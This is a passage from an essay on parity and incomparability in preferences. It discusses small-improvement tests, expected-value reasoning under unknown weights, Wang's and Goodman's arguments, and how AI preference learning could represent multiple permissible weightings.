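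They also describe a practical problem with the test. A hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs and move on to the writing samples. It would be pedantic to object that one more term of teaching experience would have made one CV better, because the committee was speaking loosely. A respondent who calls A and B equal may be speaking just as loosely, and may apply a stricter standard once A+ is added. A researcher could reduce this risk by showing A, A+ and B together before asking for any comparison, so that the respondent knows from the start how small a difference counts.

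### How well people know their own preferences

Chang replies to the ignorance view mainly that people have a special authority over their own tastes. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) develops this reply by asking whether a choice would still be difficult for someone who knew everything relevant to it. An investor who can't decide between two stocks would stop hesitating if they learned the stocks' future returns. Someone deciding whether to donate to Save the Children or Greenpeace may be unsure which cause matters more, and facts about the charities might not resolve that. But Chang's diner, who has tasted the lemon sorbet and the apple pie and cares only about taste, seems to have nothing left to learn, so ignorance can't explain why whipped cream doesn't settle the choice.

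This argument's weak point is its assumption that the diner would know which dessert they like more. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, argue that everyone has complete preferences, even irrational people. They say that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more than coffee, and that "like more" follows the same logic as "better". Speakers of Irish, Mandarin, Hindi and Finnish naturally express a preference with a comparative phrase like this. According to Dorr and colleagues, people who think they have no preference are mistaking not knowing their preference for not having one.

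On this view, the undecided participants in the headset and gift-card experiments each had a preference that they couldn't identify. Their choices probably couldn't show otherwise, because Dorr and colleagues also doubt that a preference is a disposition to choose. They have independent grounds for this doubt, since philosophers of mind largely gave up defining mental states by behaviour in the 1960s. But a preference that never affects what a person chooses is of little use to a developer. If someone remains equally willing to take the sorbet or the pie after every attempt to find out which they like more, a model that allows both choices describes them better than one that ranks one dessert above the other.

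### Expected value when the weight is unknown

The hypothesis that someone is ignorant yields a definite prediction if we also assume a rule for how they choose under uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 are equally likely to be correct.

| Option | Value if w = 0.4 | Value if w = 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6 |
| A+ = (8.5, 4) | 5.8 | 6.7 | 6.25 |
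| B = (4, 8) | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6 |

This person doesn't know whether A+ is better than B. A+ is 0.6 worse than B if w is 0.4 and 1.1 better if w is 0.6. On average it is 0.25 better, so someone who chooses by expected value should take A+ every time, even if they think B is probably better, as long as they give w = 0.4 a probability below about 65 per cent. Under parity, choosing B is also permissible, and there is no expected loss to avoid.

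If people sometimes choose B over A+, then, they aren't both uncertain in this way and choosing by expected value. They might still be uncertain and follow another rule:

| Rule | A or B | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | either | A+ |
| Highest value in the worst case | either | A+ |
| Smallest possible loss from a wrong choice | either | A+ |
| Most likely to be better | either | either |
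| Follow a fresh guess at w | each half the time | each half the time |

Someone who chooses whichever option is more likely to be better ignores how much better it might be. For them A+ and B tie, because each is better at one of the two weights. So a developer who uses the small-improvement test as evidence against ignorance needs some reason to think that people consider the size of the possible loss.

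The experiments offer only indirect evidence about this. Someone who averaged over their uncertainty about their own tastes would have a complete ranking, so the people who randomised in several rows of Agranov and Ortoleva's choice lists don't seem to be averaging in this way, unless they like to hedge. Varying the odds directly would be more informative. Experimenters could tell people that one of two stated weightings will determine their payment, and then offer them A+ or B. People who choose A+ consistently in that task but not in the original one probably don't see the original choice as a gamble on an unknown weight.

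The prediction also depends on how we measure value. So far the two weights have added up to 1. Suppose instead that the first dimension is pay and the person measures everything in units of pay. A unit of the second dimension is then worth 1.5 units of pay if w is 0.4, and two-thirds of a unit if w is 0.6. Each weight still ranks the options as before, but the averages become 12.33 for A, 12.83 for A+ and 12.67 for B. B now has a higher average than A, and would still have one if A's pay rose only from 8 to 8.2. The options themselves don't show which scale is right. A researcher should therefore use an improvement large enough to put A+ ahead on any reasonable scale, and repeat the test with an improved version of B.

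### Information, time and advice

A person who is ignorant of the correct weight should be willing to give up some value to learn it, just as they should wait if waiting would reveal it. In the example with two weights, learning w before choosing between A+ and B raises the average value from 6.25 to 6.55, so they should give up at most 0.3 to learn it. Someone who thinks both weights are permissible should give up nothing for this information.

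Ignorance of facts is easier to test for than ignorance of weights, because a researcher can tell people more about what the two jobs involve but not how much those facts matter. If the extra information settles the choice, they were probably unsure about the facts. If it doesn't, they may still be unsure how much the facts matter, which is the kind of ignorance that looks most like parity.

Giving people time to think has a different problem. Wang and Chang both hold that people who have no preference can form one by deliberating, without learning anything new. For example, Sartre's student might decide to join the Free French and become someone who cares more about the fight. His hesitation would end, just as it would if he had discovered the right answer. A researcher who sees only that people settle on an option after a week can't tell whether they found an answer or made a commitment.

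Advice may be more useful. Suppose the uncertain person in the table hears that a well-informed adviser prefers B, and believes that such advisers are right 80 per cent of the time. The probability that w is 0.4 rises from 50 to 80 per cent, which puts A+ 0.26 behind B on average, so the person should switch to B. If A+ and B are on a par, the adviser's preference shows only how the adviser weighs the two dimensions, and is no evidence that choosing A+ would be a mistake.

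To use this test, a researcher would need to know how strongly people respond to advice when a question certainly has a right answer. The line-length task from Duffy and Smith's experiment could provide a benchmark. If people often change their minds about the lines when a reliable adviser disagrees, but rarely do so about A+ and B, they probably don't treat the comparison between A+ and B as having one right answer. The test works best for impersonal questions, such as which of two public policies is better. With desserts, people could ignore an adviser because the adviser doesn't share their taste. People may also follow advice out of politeness or to stop hesitating.

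Even a successful advice test would show only that people treat a question as if it had no single right answer. They could be wrong about that, just as people who look for a correct weight can be wrong to think there is one.

### Wang's argument about choice data

Wang argues that choice behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. Wang calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they aren't equal, which includes parity. Suppose someone books a holiday in Lisbon instead of Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or started without a preference and formed one by deliberating. A reward model trained on the booking gives Lisbon a higher score in all three cases.

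This is clearly correct for a single choice. But Wang's conclusion is too strong for equality, because the small-improvement pattern can rule equality out unless people are making mistakes that produce the same pattern. Wang's argument is more convincing for uncertainty, since a person who makes a new guess at w each time can make the same choices as a person who picks a new permissible ordering each time.

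The argument is strongest when people have settled preferences. Two people might both use w = 0.6, though one thinks that using 0.4 would be a mistake and the other thinks it would be fine. They would make the same choice from every menu, decline the same offers and refuse to pay for the same coin tosses. They differ only in what they believe about preferences that neither of them has. Whether 0.4 is permissible doesn't depend on what either of them believes.

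Wang gives a useful hypothetical example of incommensurability without ignorance. Every expert in ethics agrees on which values matter, and all of them are certain that no precise set of weights is correct. They have nothing left to find out, but they would still judge some options incommensurable. A developer could learn this only from the experts' judgements about the weights, because their choices would just show which weights they happened to use.

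### Asking whether the opposite choice would be a mistake

Wang doubts that collecting those judgements directly would work on a large scale. Most people have never come across the concept of incommensurability, and respondents who tick a box marked "incommensurable" would need to distinguish it reliably from being indifferent or unsure. Training experts to do this might produce better labels, but a small group wouldn't represent the population and would lack democratic legitimacy. A language model trained to predict the labels could do no better than the labels.

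However, people may not need the concept, because a researcher can ask them for the three comparisons in the small-improvement test and work out from their answers whether they treat A and B as equal. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment suggests that ordinary people can report a gap in their preferences, but it doesn't show that they can tell parity from ignorance, which is the harder part of Wang's objection.

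A researcher could ask respondents, "Could someone who knew everything relevant choose the other option without making a mistake?" Respondents can misunderstand this question in at least three ways. Some will say yes because they don't want to criticise anyone, and others because they can't tell which option is better. A third group will say yes but mean that the other choice is wrong, though understandable given what most people know.

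Questions with known answers can show how common these misunderstandings are. If two lines differ by one pixel, a person may have no idea which is longer, but should still say that one of the two answers is wrong. Someone who says neither answer would be a mistake is reporting uncertainty or being polite. Similarly, if respondents agree that only pay and how interesting the work is should count, they should say that choosing A over A+ would be a mistake. A developer could keep the answers of people who pass these checks and treat their judgements about A and B as better evidence of parity. As with the constraints in robust ordinal regression, each "mistake" verdict would then rule out some weights, and each "no mistake" verdict would show that the person accepts more than one.

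An objection that Rabinowicz credits to Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud affects how to interpret the answers. If preferring A means finding the reasons for A stronger than the reasons for B, then it seems inconsistent to prefer A and deny that A is better. To be consistent, anyone with a settled preference for A would have to call the opposite preference a mistake, and only undecided people could consistently report parity. The question would then miss many cases of parity, because people often settle on a preference.

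Rabinowicz replies that people can see their own weighting as optional. This is plausible for choices between jobs. Many people say that a different choice would have been right for someone else, though they may mean only that other people have different needs. A researcher should therefore ask whether the respondent, with the same needs and information, could reasonably have preferred the other job. If many people who prefer A say yes, then people can hold both attitudes at once. Whether the attitudes are consistent would remain a question for philosophers. Rabinowicz's later account makes the combination easier to accept, because it allows someone to favour A more strongly than B without having compared the reasons for each.

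Researchers could also check whether people's answers change on reflection. Deliberation can create a preference, so researchers should track the judgement about mistakes separately from the preference. Suppose someone is undecided between A and B on Monday and says that neither choice would be a mistake, but by Friday they prefer A. If they still say that choosing B would be no mistake, they still judge the options to be on a par, even though they are no longer undecided. If they now call B a mistake, they may have discovered that A is better, or they may be defending a decision they have already made. To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask the person what consideration changed their mind, then put it to someone who prefers B.

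Careful questioning can show which preference orderings people accept as permissible after reflection. These judgements can still be wrong, as can preferences that survive reflection. To conclude that the orderings are permissible, a developer has to assume that reflective judgement is a good guide to value.

### Goodman's and Chang's proposals for AI systems

Goodman concludes, more pessimistically, that AI systems can't resolve hard choices and shouldn't try to. Goodman is criticising inverse reinforcement learning. On Chang's theory, when the reasons for two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. What the person values then results partly from the choice, so earlier behaviour can't reveal it. Goodman also cites psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them.

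This is a good reason not to expect a single reward function to predict what someone will do in a hard choice, but it is a weaker objection to learning a set of reward functions. Goodman argues that machine learning always needs an objective that reduces everything to one number, but the number a program maximises during training need not be a measure of human value. The choice-function model of Benavoli and colleagues is fitted with a single measure of how well it explains the data, yet it returns several utility functions that rank the options differently. Such a model could represent the options a person might commit to without predicting which one they will choose.

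Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates. One definition of fairness requires men and women to have equal true positive rates, while another requires them to be equally likely to receive a positive result. Several such definitions generally can't all hold at once, and Goodman concludes that they are on a par, so people must commit to one. This doesn't follow from the conflict alone, because two definitions can be incompatible even if one is clearly better for a particular job, just as (11, 4) and B conflict on the two dimensions although every permissible weight favours (11, 4). Before treating the definitions as on a par, a developer would need to ask informed people whether choosing one over the other would be a mistake in that setting.

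In a 2024 chapter that Wang quotes, Chang also proposes that a machine should stop and wait for human input when it reaches a hard choice. The developer therefore first needs to collect judgements about which preferences are permissible, so that the machine can recognise a hard choice. The developer then needs a person's decision, and should store it separately from those judgements. If the person chooses A over B, the machine can follow that commitment in later choices, but it shouldn't conclude, as an ordinary reward model would, that weights below 0.5 are impermissible.

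Recording how the person chose would also help. Chang distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it, which means choosing it without standing behind it. A developer could ask people whether they want the system to make the same choice for them next time. Someone who committed to A may say yes, while someone who drifted into it may prefer to be asked again.

Wang objects that stopping for human input would often defeat the purpose of automation. A self-driving car can't hand control to its passenger every time safety and comfort conflict. A developer would instead have to collect people's judgements in advance, using examples of the trade-offs the car is likely to face. Wang also considers letting the system pick at random, which is fast and may be fair, but seems inappropriate for some grave decisions. A developer using this approach would need to ask people which choices they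 are willing to leave to chance, as well as which options they consider permissible.
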